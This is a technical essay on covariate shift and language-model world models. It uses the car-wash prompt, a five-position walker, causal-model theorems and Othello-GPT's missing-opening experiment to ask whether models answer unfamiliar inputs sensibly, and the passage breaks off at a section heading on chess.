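# Covariate Shift and Language-Model World Models: Do They Produce Sensible Responses to Unfamiliar Inputs?

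## Covariate shift, unfamiliar inputs and world models

Covariate shift occurs when the inputs to a predictive system change between training and use, but the correct output for each input stays the same. Language models face it constantly because people type things that nobody has typed before. One explanation for why the models often respond sensibly is that training on text gives them an internal model of the world the text describes, which also works for cases the text never covered. A rival explanation is that the training text is so large that it nearly always contains something close enough to the new input. The two explanations predict the same behaviour on most prompts, and if their predictions differ at all, they differ on unfamiliar ones.

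In one such prompt, someone writes that their car needs cleaning and that the car wash is 100 metres away, and asks whether to walk or drive. They should drive, since the car has to get there too. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) tested seven models on six phrasings of this question, and six of the seven favoured walking every time. Across this scenario and two others built the same way, those six got 9 of 108 prompts right. Only GPT-OSS-120B, a model from OpenAI, favoured driving in all six phrasings. The experimenters then varied the distance. The six failing models switched to driving at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres, and hiding or contradicting the distance moved every model towards driving. The need to bring the car lowered the preference for walking by a roughly constant amount, though it should have decided the answer at any distance. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026)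 reports the same mistake from Gemini and DeepSeek models at 50 metres.

Cars, car washes and short walks are all common in ordinary text, and the wrong answers look like a pattern learned from ordinary questions about short trips. The one correct answer, GPT-OSS-120B's "drive", is harder to interpret because it has two possible explanations. The model may have represented where the car was and where it had to be, or its training data may have included riddles with the same structure.

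### What changes and what stays the same

Under covariate shift, the probability of an input, p(x), changes, but the probability of an output given that input, p(y|x), does not. In the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, Amos Storkey gives the example of a model that estimates a person's risk of lung cancer in five years (y) from recent smoking habits (x). A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke and how much, but not the risk that goes with any particular habit, so a model that estimated that risk correctly before the ban still does afterwards.

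Two neighbouring terms are easy to confuse with this one. Label shift means that the outputs change in frequency while the inputs typical of each output stay as they were: an epidemic makes a disease more common without altering its symptoms. Concept shift means that p(y|x) itself changes, so that yesterday's right answer is wrong today. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a survey of how researchers test language systems, has a neat case in the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a review of software and praise in a review of mascara. (The survey's own name for this is "label shift". The vocabulary in this field is a mess.)

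For a language model, x is the context, which is everything the model has to work from, such as instructions, earlier conversation and pasted documents. The output y is either the next token (a word or piece of a word) or the whole answer. In next-token training, developers train the model to give high probability to each token in an enormous body of text, given the tokens before it. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller, more selective set of examples, often instructions paired with good responses.

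Whether a change in inputs counts as covariate shift depends on what y is. If y is the next token, a move to a different kind of text usually changes p(y|x) along with p(x), because the same opening words continue one way in a chemistry paper and another way on a forum. If y is the correct answer, p(y|x) stays fixed as long as the facts do, so the change is covariate shift. Users want the correct answer, but next-token training rewards the likely continuation, which can be wrong because people write down plenty of wrong answers.

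The condition can also fail because x leaves something out. Whether a museum is open depends on the day, and a prompt may not mention the day. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) distinguishes between information that is missing from the text and information that is in the text but missing from the model's internal representation. Someone reading the prompt could catch the second kind of omission, but could not work out the day if the prompt never gave it.

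Whether an input is unfamiliar also depends on which training data it is compared with. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, point out that an input can be ordinary for one stage of training and strange for another. A coding request in an odd format may resemble much of the pretraining text but nothing in the fine-tuning set. If the model fails on such a request, it probably had trouble following the instruction, and its knowledge of code may be fine.

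Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, give some idea of how large such shifts are in practice. They built 192 pairs of training and test sets from a collection of a million real user queries, with the sets in each pair differing in period, user group or place, and fine-tuned three base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on the training sets. GPT-4o then compared each model's answers with those of the same base model fine-tuned on data matching the test set. The mismatched model lost 73% of the comparisons on average, and 88% when the shift was between user groups. A loss means only that the other model's answer was judged better, so the losing answers were not necessarily bad. The results show that changes in who is asking, and when, are enough to make the choice of fine-tuning data matter.

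### Reweighting, and where it stops working

Statisticians have a standard remedy for covariate shift, and a small example shows how it works and when it fails. Suppose a model answers two types of question, A and B, whose proportions change between training and use.

| Type | Share in training | Share in use | Error rate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 2% | 0.20 / 0.90 ≈ 0.22 |
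| B | 10% | 80% | 20% | 0.80 / 0.10 = 8 |

The average error is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8% with the training mixture and 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 20% = 16.4% with the mixture in use. It more than quadruples even though the model's error rate on each type stays the same.

The last column of the table repairs the estimate. If q(x) is the probability of an input in use, each training example gets the weight

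w(x) = q(x) / p(x),

which counts an example for more when its type is more common in use than it was in training. Weighted in this way, the training data give 0.9 × 0.22 × 2% + 0.1 × 8 × 20%, which is 16.4% again. A developer who knows the two mixtures can therefore work out the error in use without collecting a single new answer.

The same weights can also be used in training. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed that they are the best choice, given enough data, when the family of models under consideration does not contain the true relationship between x and y. If the family does contain it, weighting every example equally is best. For example, no straight line fits the whole of a curve, so it is better to fit the stretch where the new inputs fall, and the weights do that. A model flexible enough to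 follow the whole curve does not require this tradeoff. Storkey concludes from this that reweighting saves computation, by letting a simple model fit just the relevant region, more than it corrects a real modelling mistake.

Weighting also reduces the effective sample size. In 1,000 training examples with the mixture above, the 100 examples of type B would carry 80% of the total weight. The weighted sample would be equivalent to about 155 equally weighted examples, by the usual formula of the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares.

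Now suppose that a type C, which never occurs in training, makes up 10% of use, with A at 20% and B at 70%. The weight for C would be 0.10 divided by zero, which is undefined. C lies outside the support of the training distribution, the set of inputs that have non-zero probability under it. Types A and B contribute 14.4 percentage points to the error in use, and type C contributes anything from 0 to 10, so the total lies between 14.4% and 24.4%. Reweighting the A and B examples cannot narrow that range. Two models that agree on every A and B question may still disagree on every C question. How a model answers C questions depends on the rule it learned from A and B, and therefore on its inductive bias, a learner's tendency to extend limited data in one way rather than another.

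### What counts as unfamiliar

A prompt's absence from the training data is not enough to put a language model in the position of type C. If it were, the model would be there nearly all the time, because almost every long prompt is a new string of words, even a routine request for a polite email. A 30-word message with only ten plausible choices at each word has 10³⁰ possible versions, far more than any corpus could hold.

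Geometry does not supply a better test. A common definition of interpolation uses the convex hull of the training points, which in two dimensions is the shape a rubber band makes when stretched around them. A new point inside the hull counts as interpolation and a point outside it as extrapolation. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) shows that with more than about 100 dimensions, practically every new point is outside. The paper starts from a theorem about points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost certainly falls inside the hull if the number of old points exceeds 2^(d/2)/d, and almost certainly outside if the number is smaller. For d = 100, the threshold is about 11 trillion points.

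Real data behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues took a random selection of the internal features that a trained image network computes for photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. With 10 features, 90% of test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 30 features, only about 1% did. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) notes that test data fall outside the hull even when they come from the same distribution as the training data, because in high dimensions nearly all the volume lies close to the boundary. Image classifiers still do very well on these test sets, so being outside the hull cannot be what makes an input hard.

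How far an input lies outside the convex hull of the training data may matter more than whether it lies outside. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) found that every test image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, was outside the training hull, but that the extent of the extrapolation was about 27% of the hull's diameter. The hull results concern images. Text becomes points in space only after a model turns it into numbers, so for language the results are more a warning about extrapolation than a measurement of it.

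Even a clear statistical difference between two bodies of text is a poor guide to whether a model will fail. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) reports tests of two classifiers on unfamiliar text. The first, trained to tell favourable from unfavourable film reviews, scored 93.8% on film reviews and 94.4% on reviews of local businesses. The second, which judged whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 90.1% to 67.5% when the examples came from a different collection. Yet in both cases a simple detector that used only word counts could tell the old texts from the new almost perfectly, scoring 99.8 out of 100. The review classifier still worked because the words that express praise and blame were much the same in both sets of reviews, and the change in subject matter was irrelevant to its task.

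When we call an input "out-of-distribution" (OOD), the usual term for one that is unlikely or impossible under the training distribution, we should therefore say in what respect. For a language model, it helps to consider the state, meaning the facts about the situation that determine what can follow. For example, if a model is trained on chess games written as lists of moves, the state is the position on the board, together with a few facts such as whose turn it is. An input can then be novel to three different degrees.

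- **A new string for a familiar state.** The openings 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 and 1. Nf3 Nc6 2. e4 e5 are different texts that lead to the same position. A model may have seen one order of moves a thousand times and the other never.
- **A new state under familiar rules.** Most chess games soon reach a position that no recorded game contains, although every piece still moves as it always did.
- **New rules.** A prompt might announce that bishops now move like knights and knights like bishops, and ask for a legal move.

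The car-wash prompt belongs to the second grade at most, because its rule, that a car must be at the car wash to be cleaned there, is not new.

A rule change stated in the prompt is a severe covariate shift, not a concept shift, because the prompt is part of the input. "Ordinary chess, this position" and "bishops and knights swapped, this position" are two different values of x, each with its own correct answer, which hasn't changed. The survey of generalisation research describes converting concept shift to covariate shift in the same way for product reviews. "It doesn't run" is a complaint about software but praise for mascara, and adding the product type to the input removes the contradiction. If the chess swap were unannounced, it would be concept shift, and a model that kept playing ordinary chess would be making mistakes that nobody could have avoided.

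Outsiders can rarely tell which grade a given prompt belongs to, because developers seldom publish their training data. A separate literature covers ways of measuring the overlap. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, notes that training on a broad mixture of text makes many new domains less unfamiliar than they look, and that a model can seem robust merely because a benchmark resembles its training data. Such success is memorised coverage, meaning that it comes from training examples identical or close to the test case rather than from a rule that applies more widely.

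### World models, heuristics and sensible responses

The term "world model" has no settled meaning. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds it applied to video generators, learned simulators and even policies for choosing actions, and defines it broadly as any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics. A narrower sense is more useful for the question of unfamiliar inputs. In this sense, a world model is an internal representation of states, together with rules for how they change and what follows from them, that the model uses to produce its output. The chess model has one if it tracks where the pieces are, updates that record with each move, and uses the result to choose its next move.

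This divides the work into two steps. State inference goes from the text to the state it describes: from the list of moves to the position. Rule application goes from the state to the output: from the position to the legal moves, or the good ones. If the answer depends on the text only through the state s, then

p(y|x) = Σₛ p(s|x) · p(y|s),

where the sum runs over the possible states. The formula shows how a world model could get around the division by zero. A new order of moves has no weight as a string, since its training probability is nil, yet it may lead to a position well inside the support of the training data. Once state inference has done its job, nothing about the case is new. An unseen position is a harder case, but the rules that apply to it (how a rook moves, what counts as check) had plenty of examples in other positions. Newly announced rules demand most, because the model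 must then treat the rules themselves as something it reads from the prompt.

A world model does not guarantee sensible responses to unfamiliar inputs. The language model must also learn to infer the state from the input, and this inference may fail on an unusual string before any of the world model's rules are applied. Theorems are needed to settle whether robust behaviour requires a world model at all.

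The alternative is a heuristic, a shortcut that gives right answers on a limited range of inputs without representing the whole state. "If a white knight has moved to f3, it may move to e5 next" is a decent heuristic for legal moves. It fails when White's own pawn is on e5, or when moving the knight would expose the white king to attack. In typical games it might fail so rarely that the failures would barely lower an accuracy score. Judging the car-wash question by distance is also a heuristic, and it works well for trips to the bakery.

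Accuracy alone cannot show which of these a model is using. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give the example of a program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves in a table. Tic-tac-toe is small enough for the table to be complete, so no test of behaviour inside the game would reveal the lookup, but calling the program a model of the game seems unhelpful. They instead say that a network contains a world model if some simple function of its internal activations, called a probe when researchers train it for this purpose, recovers the state of the world. They add three conditions to exclude trivial cases. An equally simple function of the raw input must not recover the state just as well, since the network would then have added nothing. The state must not be readable directly from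 the output, since the task would then have forced the network to represent it. The representation should also have a causal effect on what the network produces.

Their definition covers only states, not the rules by which states change, so a network could satisfy it and still lack half of what it needs to handle unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues also allow that a network may combine a world model with heuristics, and that a general-purpose language model may have world models that operate only in certain domains. These mixed cases are probably the most common. If so, asking whether a language model "has a world model" is too coarse, and we need to specify a domain and a kind of input.

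A response is sensible if it is correct, follows the rules of the situation, or states that the answer is not known. For the chess model facing a strange position, any legal move is sensible, even a poor one. If the record of the game is garbled and fits several positions, pointing that out is also sensible. The standard is deliberately lenient because a model can understand a situation well enough to respect its rules without being able to find the best answer. However, a model that always said it didn't know would pass, so tests have to count refusals separately from correct answers. The standard rules out fluent wrong answers, which Wang and colleagues regard as the characteristic failure of these systems. "Walk, it's only 100 metres" is an example of this failure, whereas "Drive, unless the car is already there" is a very good answer.

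## The theoretical case that a world model helps

The argument that a world model helps with unfamiliar inputs has four premises. Two are about the world behind the text. They are that many different inputs lead to the same state, and that the correct answer depends on the input only through that state. The other two are that the model infers the right state from the new input, and that it applies the right rule to that state. If all four hold, the model answers correctly whether or not its training data contained anything like the input. The argument is valid, but training may not make the two premises about the model true.

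### A walker on five positions

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, state the premises about the world formally. Some function φ maps each input x to a state φ(x), and the correct output is y = g(φ(x)), where g depends only on the state. In one of their test worlds, a walker starts at position 1 on a line of five positions and makes a series of moves, each left, stay or right. It cannot go left from 1 or right from 5. The text records the moves but not the position.

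There are about 2.8 × 10⁴³ legal strings of 100 moves. Vafa and colleagues trained their models on 100,000 of these strings (10 million moves), so almost every string in a fresh test is new. But every string ends with the walker at one of only five positions, and about 7 × 10⁴² of them end at position 3. A small table can list the legal moves from each position and where each move leads.

| Position | After left | After stay | After right |
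|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | illegal | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | illegal |

A model needs only this table and a running record of the position to predict the legal moves after any string. Each of the 13 legal entries comes up roughly 770,000 times in 10 million random moves, so the data contain many examples of every legal entry, though almost certainly none of any particular long string.

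Now suppose the training strings never had more than three stays in a row, and a user enters one with fifty. The string is outside the support of the training distribution, but the position it leads to is ordinary.

The table does not help if the state itself is new. Suppose training excludes every string that visits position 5. About 4.5 × 10⁴¹ strings remain, but the table loses its bottom row and the entry for moving right from 4. If the walker moves right from 4 in a test string, a model that stored the table has no entry for that move. But a model that learned one rule for all positions, "right adds one and left subtracts one", puts the walker at 5, and back at 4 if the next move is left.

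Even the shared rule has limits here, because the remaining strings are exactly those that a line of four positions would allow. "Right adds one" and "right adds one, except at 4, where there is a wall" therefore fit the training data equally well, and a model that learned the second rule would have made no mistake. The training data would also be the same whether the line ended at 5 or at 600. The shared rule gives the new position but not the legal moves there, and the sensible response to a question about those moves is that they can't be known from the training data.

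### An odd prompt as evidence about the world

Ordinary text comes from a great many worlds and seldom announces which one. An ideal predictor would therefore extend the sum over states to a sum over sources:

P(next | prompt) = Σ_w P(next | w) · P(w | prompt).

Here w is a possible source of the text, together with its current state. By Bayes' rule, P(w | prompt) is proportional to P(prompt | w) · P(w), or how likely the source is to produce the prompt times how common the source is. An odd prompt is therefore evidence about where it came from.

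Suppose that 98% of the training text comes from walkers on four positions, 1% from walkers on five, and 1% from a faulty recorder that types the three moves at random. The prompt is "right, right, right, right". A walker on four positions cannot produce it. A walker on five positions, choosing evenly among its legal moves, produces it with probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/54, and the faulty recorder does so with probability 1/81. Because these two sources are equally common in the training text, the predictor assigns 60% to the five-position line and 40% to the recorder. For the next move, it assigns about 43% each to "left" and "stay", and 13% to another "right". This prediction is reasonable even though the prompt fits hardly any of the training text.

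If we remove the 1% of text that comes from five-position lines, the faulty recorder is the only explanation left, and the best possible prediction gives each of the three moves a probability of one third. That prediction is useless to someone who wants to know where the walker was. The same thing can happen with real prompts. If a prompt opens by reporting that a bank has repossessed the Moon, its most likely source is a humorist, and its most likely continuation is more of the joke. A model that continues the joke predicts the text well but gives a poor answer to a user who sincerely wants to know what would happen to the tides. Fine-tuning on instructions is partly an attempt to make the most likely continuation a useful answer.

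The formula also describes an ideal that training enforces more strongly on common prompts than on rare ones. A prompt's contribution to the training loss is proportional to how often it occurs, so if a network averages over worlds correctly on common prompts, responding senselessly to very rare ones only slightly increases the loss. Whether the network also averages correctly on rare prompts depends on how it computes the average.

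Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove that a capable agent cannot avoid telling worlds apart in some way. Their agent sees its own history but gets no label for the world it is in. Suppose two worlds share a state at which the right action in one is the wrong action in the other, as when moving right from position 4 is safe on one line and ruinous on another. An agent that is close to optimal in both worlds must, on reaching that state, have different things in memory depending on the world. Yamin and colleagues measure the difference by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The distance is at least

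1 − η₁ − η₂,

where η₁ and η₂ are the agent's permitted shortfall from the optimum divided, in each world, by the cost of choosing wrongly at the shared state (allowing for how often and how late the agent gets there). If both ratios are 10%, the distance is at least 0.8. But where some single action works well enough in both worlds, nothing forces the agent to distinguish them, and it can go on confusing them at no cost until a new task makes the difference matter.

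### Robust agents and causal models

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby summarized a theorem as saying that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, but they had proved much less. As Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, the theorem establishes only that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state, and that function could be trivial. Richens and Everitt's own result is much less ambiguous.

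They describe the environment by a causal Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables directly influence which, together with the probability of each variable given its direct causes. An agent observes some of the variables, makes a decision, and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. Its regret is the expected utility of the best policy minus that of its own. A shift is a local intervention, which replaces a variable's value with a fixed function of that value, such as setting a temperature to 20 degrees, adding 5 degrees to it, or swapping yes and no. Random mixtures of such changes also count.

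Richens and Everitt prove three things about this setting:

- If an agent decides optimally under every mixture of local interventions, its decisions determine the causal network, both diagram and probabilities, for all the variables that influence utility. The exceptions are finely tuned cases that make up a vanishing share of possible tasks.
- If the agent's regret is at most δ under every such shift, its decisions determine an approximate network. For small δ the errors in the probabilities grow linearly with δ, and some weak causal links may be missing.
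- In the other direction, an approximate causal model with errors of at most a small ε is enough to find policies whose regret grows linearly with ε.

The proof recovers the network by finding the shifts at which the agent's decision flips. In a toy case, an agent scores a point for carrying an umbrella on a wet day or leaving it at home on a dry one, so it should carry the umbrella when the chance of rain exceeds 50%. We tell the agent that a machine will force rain with probability r and otherwise leave the weather alone. If the natural chance of rain is p, the chance is now r + (1 − r)p. If an optimal agent begins to carry the umbrella at r = 0.375, we can infer that p is 0.2, because 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5. If we allow the agent a regret of 0.02, it may flip anywhere between about 0.36 and 0.39, and from a flip at 0.375 we can infer only that p lies between about 0.18 and 0.22. Doubling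 the permitted regret roughly doubles that range.

The result depends heavily on its assumptions. The agent's decision must not affect the variables that determine its utility, which suits a classifier but not a robot. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) has since proved a version without this restriction. The best decision must also depend on the distribution of the environment, since otherwise one fixed policy would work under every shift. Finally, the shifts must cover every relevant variable, including those the agent never observes. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that is robust to fewer shifts to have learned less causal knowledge, but still some.

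They also let the agent know which shift has occurred. This strengthens the result, because adapting to an unknown shift is harder than adapting to a known one and so requires at least as much knowledge. They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. The doctor can't experiment on them, and must work out from existing knowledge how the treatment alters diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

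Richens and Everitt use "covariate shift" to mean an intervention on the inputs. The strict definition also requires p(y|x) to stay the same, and whether it does depends on the direction of causation. Smoking causes cancer, so a smoking ban doesn't change the cancer risk for smokers or for nonsmokers. But a model that predicts flu from fever has the effect as its input. Suppose that 20 of 100 patients have flu, and that 18 of those 20 have a fever, as do 8 of the other 80. Of the 74 patients without a fever, 2 have flu, or about 3%. If the hospital then gives everyone a drug that suppresses fever, no patient has a fever and 20% of them have flu, but a model that relied on the old p(y|x) would still estimate 3%.

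The model could not have learned from the table of 100 patients whether flu causes fever or fever causes flu. Any joint distribution factors both as p(x) · p(y|x) and as p(y) · p(x|y), so the same counts are compatible with either direction. Determining the direction generally requires interventions, data from the new ward or further assumptions. Adapting to this sort of shift therefore implicitly requires causal discovery. Language models may be better placed to do this than a model trained only on the table, because people write down causal claims as well as counts, and plenty of text explains that bringing down a fever does not cure the flu.

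### Goals that take many steps

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the world fixed and vary the goal instead. They argue against the view, which they trace to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, that the world is its own best model and that an agent can behave intelligently without representing it internally.

In their setting, the agent observes the state fully, there are finitely many states, every state is reachable from every other, and the transition probabilities never change. A world model is an estimate of those probabilities, P(s′|s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. Goals are sequences of subgoals, or a choice between such sequences, and the depth n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. An agent with failure rate δ achieves every goal up to depth n with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible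 probability. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of such an agent determines an estimate of each transition probability P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and a failure rate of 10%, the bound is about 0.24 at depth 11, 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.024 at depth 1,001, so agents that can carry out longer plans must have better models. But for a transition with P = 0.01, the bound at depth 101 is 0.015, which is larger than P itself, so the theorem is compatible with an agent whose policy treats the transition as impossible. This gap matters for unfamiliar inputs because a transition that was rare in training may be common in use.

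The proof has the agent choose between two goals, such as "in the next 20 attempts to move right from here, succeed at most k times" and "succeed more than k times", and its first action commits it to one of them. A competent agent picks the likelier goal, so the value of k at which its choice switches can be used to estimate the probability of success. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided the failure rate is below one half (nothing could be learned from an agent that tossed a coin for every choice). In an example with a true probability of 0.35, 20 attempts and a failure rate of 20%, the switch comes at 5, 6 or 7 successes, which puts the estimate between 0.25 and 0.35.

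The guarantee does not hold for myopic agents, whose goals must all be met immediately after their first action. Richens and colleagues construct a myopic agent that is optimal whatever the transition probabilities are, so its policy contains no information about those probabilities.

Next-token prediction can require part of a world model even though it looks only one step ahead. Training rewards a language model for the probabilities it gives to the next token, not just for its top choice, and the model has to produce these probabilities after every stretch of text. In the walker example, the probabilities must change when the walker is next to a wall, which requires some record of earlier moves. But positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow the same three moves, so next-token training does not require the model's output to differ among them. Experiments are needed to determine whether the inductive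 bias of trained networks leads them to distinguish these positions anyway.

Richens and colleagues tested their procedure on a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth, the agents failed completely on some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption that an agent is competent at every goal. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error fell roughly as 1/√n as the agents mastered deeper goals. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, later proved a version that needs only low average regret over a set of test goals. Its bound on the model's error is also an average, so the error could still be large in one part of the world. Nayebi also states that no such theorem can guarantee that an agent draws distinctions its goals never test.

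The result also depends on what the goals refer to. Cifuentes shows that it holds even when the agent only partially observes the state, which surprisingly includes a world where every state looks the same. The goals still refer to the true states, so the agent must have the right probabilities to choose its bets, even if it never finds out whether it won. If the goals referred only to observations, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. Next-token training is uncomfortably close to that case, because its targets are pieces of text.

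The closest of these results to language models is in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026). The paper proves that an agent that can carry out a set of instructions given in words must have a partial world model, one that predicts the outcomes of the actions relevant to those instructions. Its experiments are in tabletop robotics, where such a model might predict what happens when a gripper next to an orange block tries to pick it up.

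Richens and colleagues also conclude that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to a new goal. If two features of a state change together, an agent may be able to plan for any goal using only the transition probabilities, even though these do not show which feature causes the other. Once somebody intervenes on one of the features, the agent needs to know which causes which. The 2024 theorem is therefore more relevant to covariate shift, but it also requires a more demanding assumption.

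### From the theorems to language models

The necessity theorems show that if an agent does well under enough shifts, or at enough goals, then one could extract a model of the world from its behaviour. Whether a language model does well under enough shifts is the point in dispute, so it would be circular to cite the theorems as evidence that it does. They are more useful in reverse, because they imply that a system whose policy encodes no adequate causal model must do badly under some local intervention, however good its results on familiar inputs. They do not show which intervention that is, or whether anyone will ever encounter it.

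Richens and Everitt give a reason to expect this robustness. An agent trained across many environments is under pressure to learn a causal model, because it cannot succeed in all of them without one, and it could then use that model for tasks it was not trained on. The internet text that language models train on is also varied. Richens and Everitt acknowledge, however, that no amount of pressure will produce a causal model that the training data do not identify.

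The theorems also use "contain" in a weak sense. They show that a policy carries the same information as a world model, so an outsider could reconstruct the model by asking the policy enough questions. A giant table listing the best decision for every shift would meet this standard, but like the lookup table for tic-tac-toe, it would not be a world model in the narrow sense. Richens and colleagues state that they prove a model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. Similarly, the sufficiency theorem shows that good decisions can be computed from a causal model, but a network may represent the state correctly and still compute its output from something else.

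The theorems support the premise of state inference least. The agent sees the state in the 2025 setting and receives a description of the shift in the 2024 setting, but a language model has to infer the state from a string. When the walker stays put fifty times in a row, a network that tracks the position by adding and subtracting will be unaffected, but one that estimates it from the last twenty moves will lose track of it. Even if the second network has a flawless table of rules, it will then apply those rules to the wrong position.

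Even if state inference works and the model uses the inferred state, the question remains of which rule it learned. The no-free-lunch theorem, published by David Wolpert in 1996, is discouraging on this point. As Vafa and colleagues loosely state it, no learner does better on average than any other if any function at all could have generated the data. For example, three unseen yes-or-no questions have eight possible answer keys, and any set of guesses gets an average of 1.5 right across the eight.

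Learning is still possible under the theorem because real-world labels are not assigned at random. But success on unseen inputs requires an inductive bias that suits the world, and a world model is a very strong bias of that kind. There are 2 to the power of 2.8 × 10⁴³ ways to assign yes or no to the walker's strings of 100 moves, but only 2⁵, or 32, of them depend on the final position alone. A learner restricted to those 32 needs one labelled string for each position and can then label all the rest. If only position 5 has no example, two of the 32 remain, and the learner has to guess the label for strings that end there.

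Ordinary testing doesn't reveal which bias a network has. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. One of its examples is a simple epidemic model. In the early weeks, the growth in cases depends only on the difference between the transmission rate and the recovery rate. Rates of 0.3 and 0.1 per day therefore produce the same early curve as rates of 0.7 and 0.5, and fitting that curve more carefully can't distinguish them. But the first pair leads to a peak with 30% of the population infected at once, while the second leads to a peak under 5%.

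Neural networks have far more ways to agree on the training domain and differ elsewhere. The same work compares copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, and of BERT, an early language model, that differed only in the random seed used in training. The copies scored almost the same on the standard tests but differed more on tests with shifted inputs. The two rules for the walker, with and without a wall at position 4, are a small example of the same problem. A developer could train a model on some of the four-position strings, see it score 100% on the rest, and still not know where it would put a walker who moved right from 4.

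## Board-game models tested on games and positions left out of training

It is hard to check which rule a network has learned from ordinary text, because nobody can list the states of the world behind the text or search everything the network read. Board games avoid both problems. A short program can compute the exact position after any sequence of moves, and experimenters choose the training games, so they can leave out a particular kind of game or position. If the network still plays legally in the excluded cases, the experimenters then need to work out how much those cases had in common with the included ones.

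### Othello-GPT and the missing opening

The method goes back to Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*. Li and two of the co-authors later proposed the definition of a world model given earlier. They trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on transcripts of Othello games. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. The game starts with four discs in the centre, so a transcript is a list of up to 60 squares. Othello-GPT received only these lists, without the board or the rules. The names of the squares were arbitrary labels that did not indicate, for example, that C4 is next to B4.

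Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. On games outside that set, the move it rated most probable was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. They then trained another copy on 20 million games, none of which began with C5, one of the four legal opening moves. This left out a quarter of all possible games, but the rate of illegal top choices rose only to 0.02%. Even if just a quarter of the test games opened with C5, the rate on those games could be at most about 0.08%.

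Every sequence beginning with C5 was outside the support of the network's training distribution, so the network cannot have been looking up transcripts. Many of the resulting boards, however, were within that support. Li and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. This can happen as early as the third move, since C5, C6, D6 and D6, C6, C5 both leave five black discs and two white ones on the same squares, with White to move. The training data could include the version that starts with D6, so from the third move onwards, a C5 game of this kind can reach boards that also occur in training games, even though its sequence of moves does not.

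The four openings are also equivalent by symmetry. Swapping rows and columns leaves the starting position unchanged and turns every C5 game into an E3 game, so the missing quarter contained no kind of situation absent from the other three. Othello-GPT could not exploit this symmetry directly, because a mirrored game is a different list of words, but legal play does not require it. A move is legal if, in at least one direction from the chosen square, an unbroken run of opposing discs is followed by one of the player's own. Counting every playable square, direction and run length gives 960 such patterns. Twenty million games contain more than a billion moves, so the training data could include many examples of these patterns without any C5 games. A network that tracked the board and stored all 960 patterns could play legally on boards it had never seen, much as the table of 13 legal entries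 was enough for the walker.

There is some evidence of such a store. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, used small decision trees to predict the activity of individual neurons from the contents of a few squares. In one layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of 2,048 neurons, some of which respond when a particular diagonal makes a move legal. Whether to call these neurons a collection of heuristics or an implementation of the rule depends partly on whether they cover all 960 patterns. A complete collection implements the rule for this board, but if a pattern is missing, the network will misjudge any move that only that pattern makes legal.

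The 0.02% also counts only the network's top choice. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) added up the probability that the original Othello-GPT gives to all illegal moves, such as playing on an occupied square or on one that traps no opposing discs. The total grows during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. A program that picked moves in proportion to these probabilities would break the rules far more often than one that always played the top choice.

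The missing-opening experiment is thus good evidence that Othello-GPT copes with new strings, and much weaker evidence about new states. (Li and colleagues also edited the network's internal record of the board and found that its predicted moves changed to match.)

### Chess boards with too many queens

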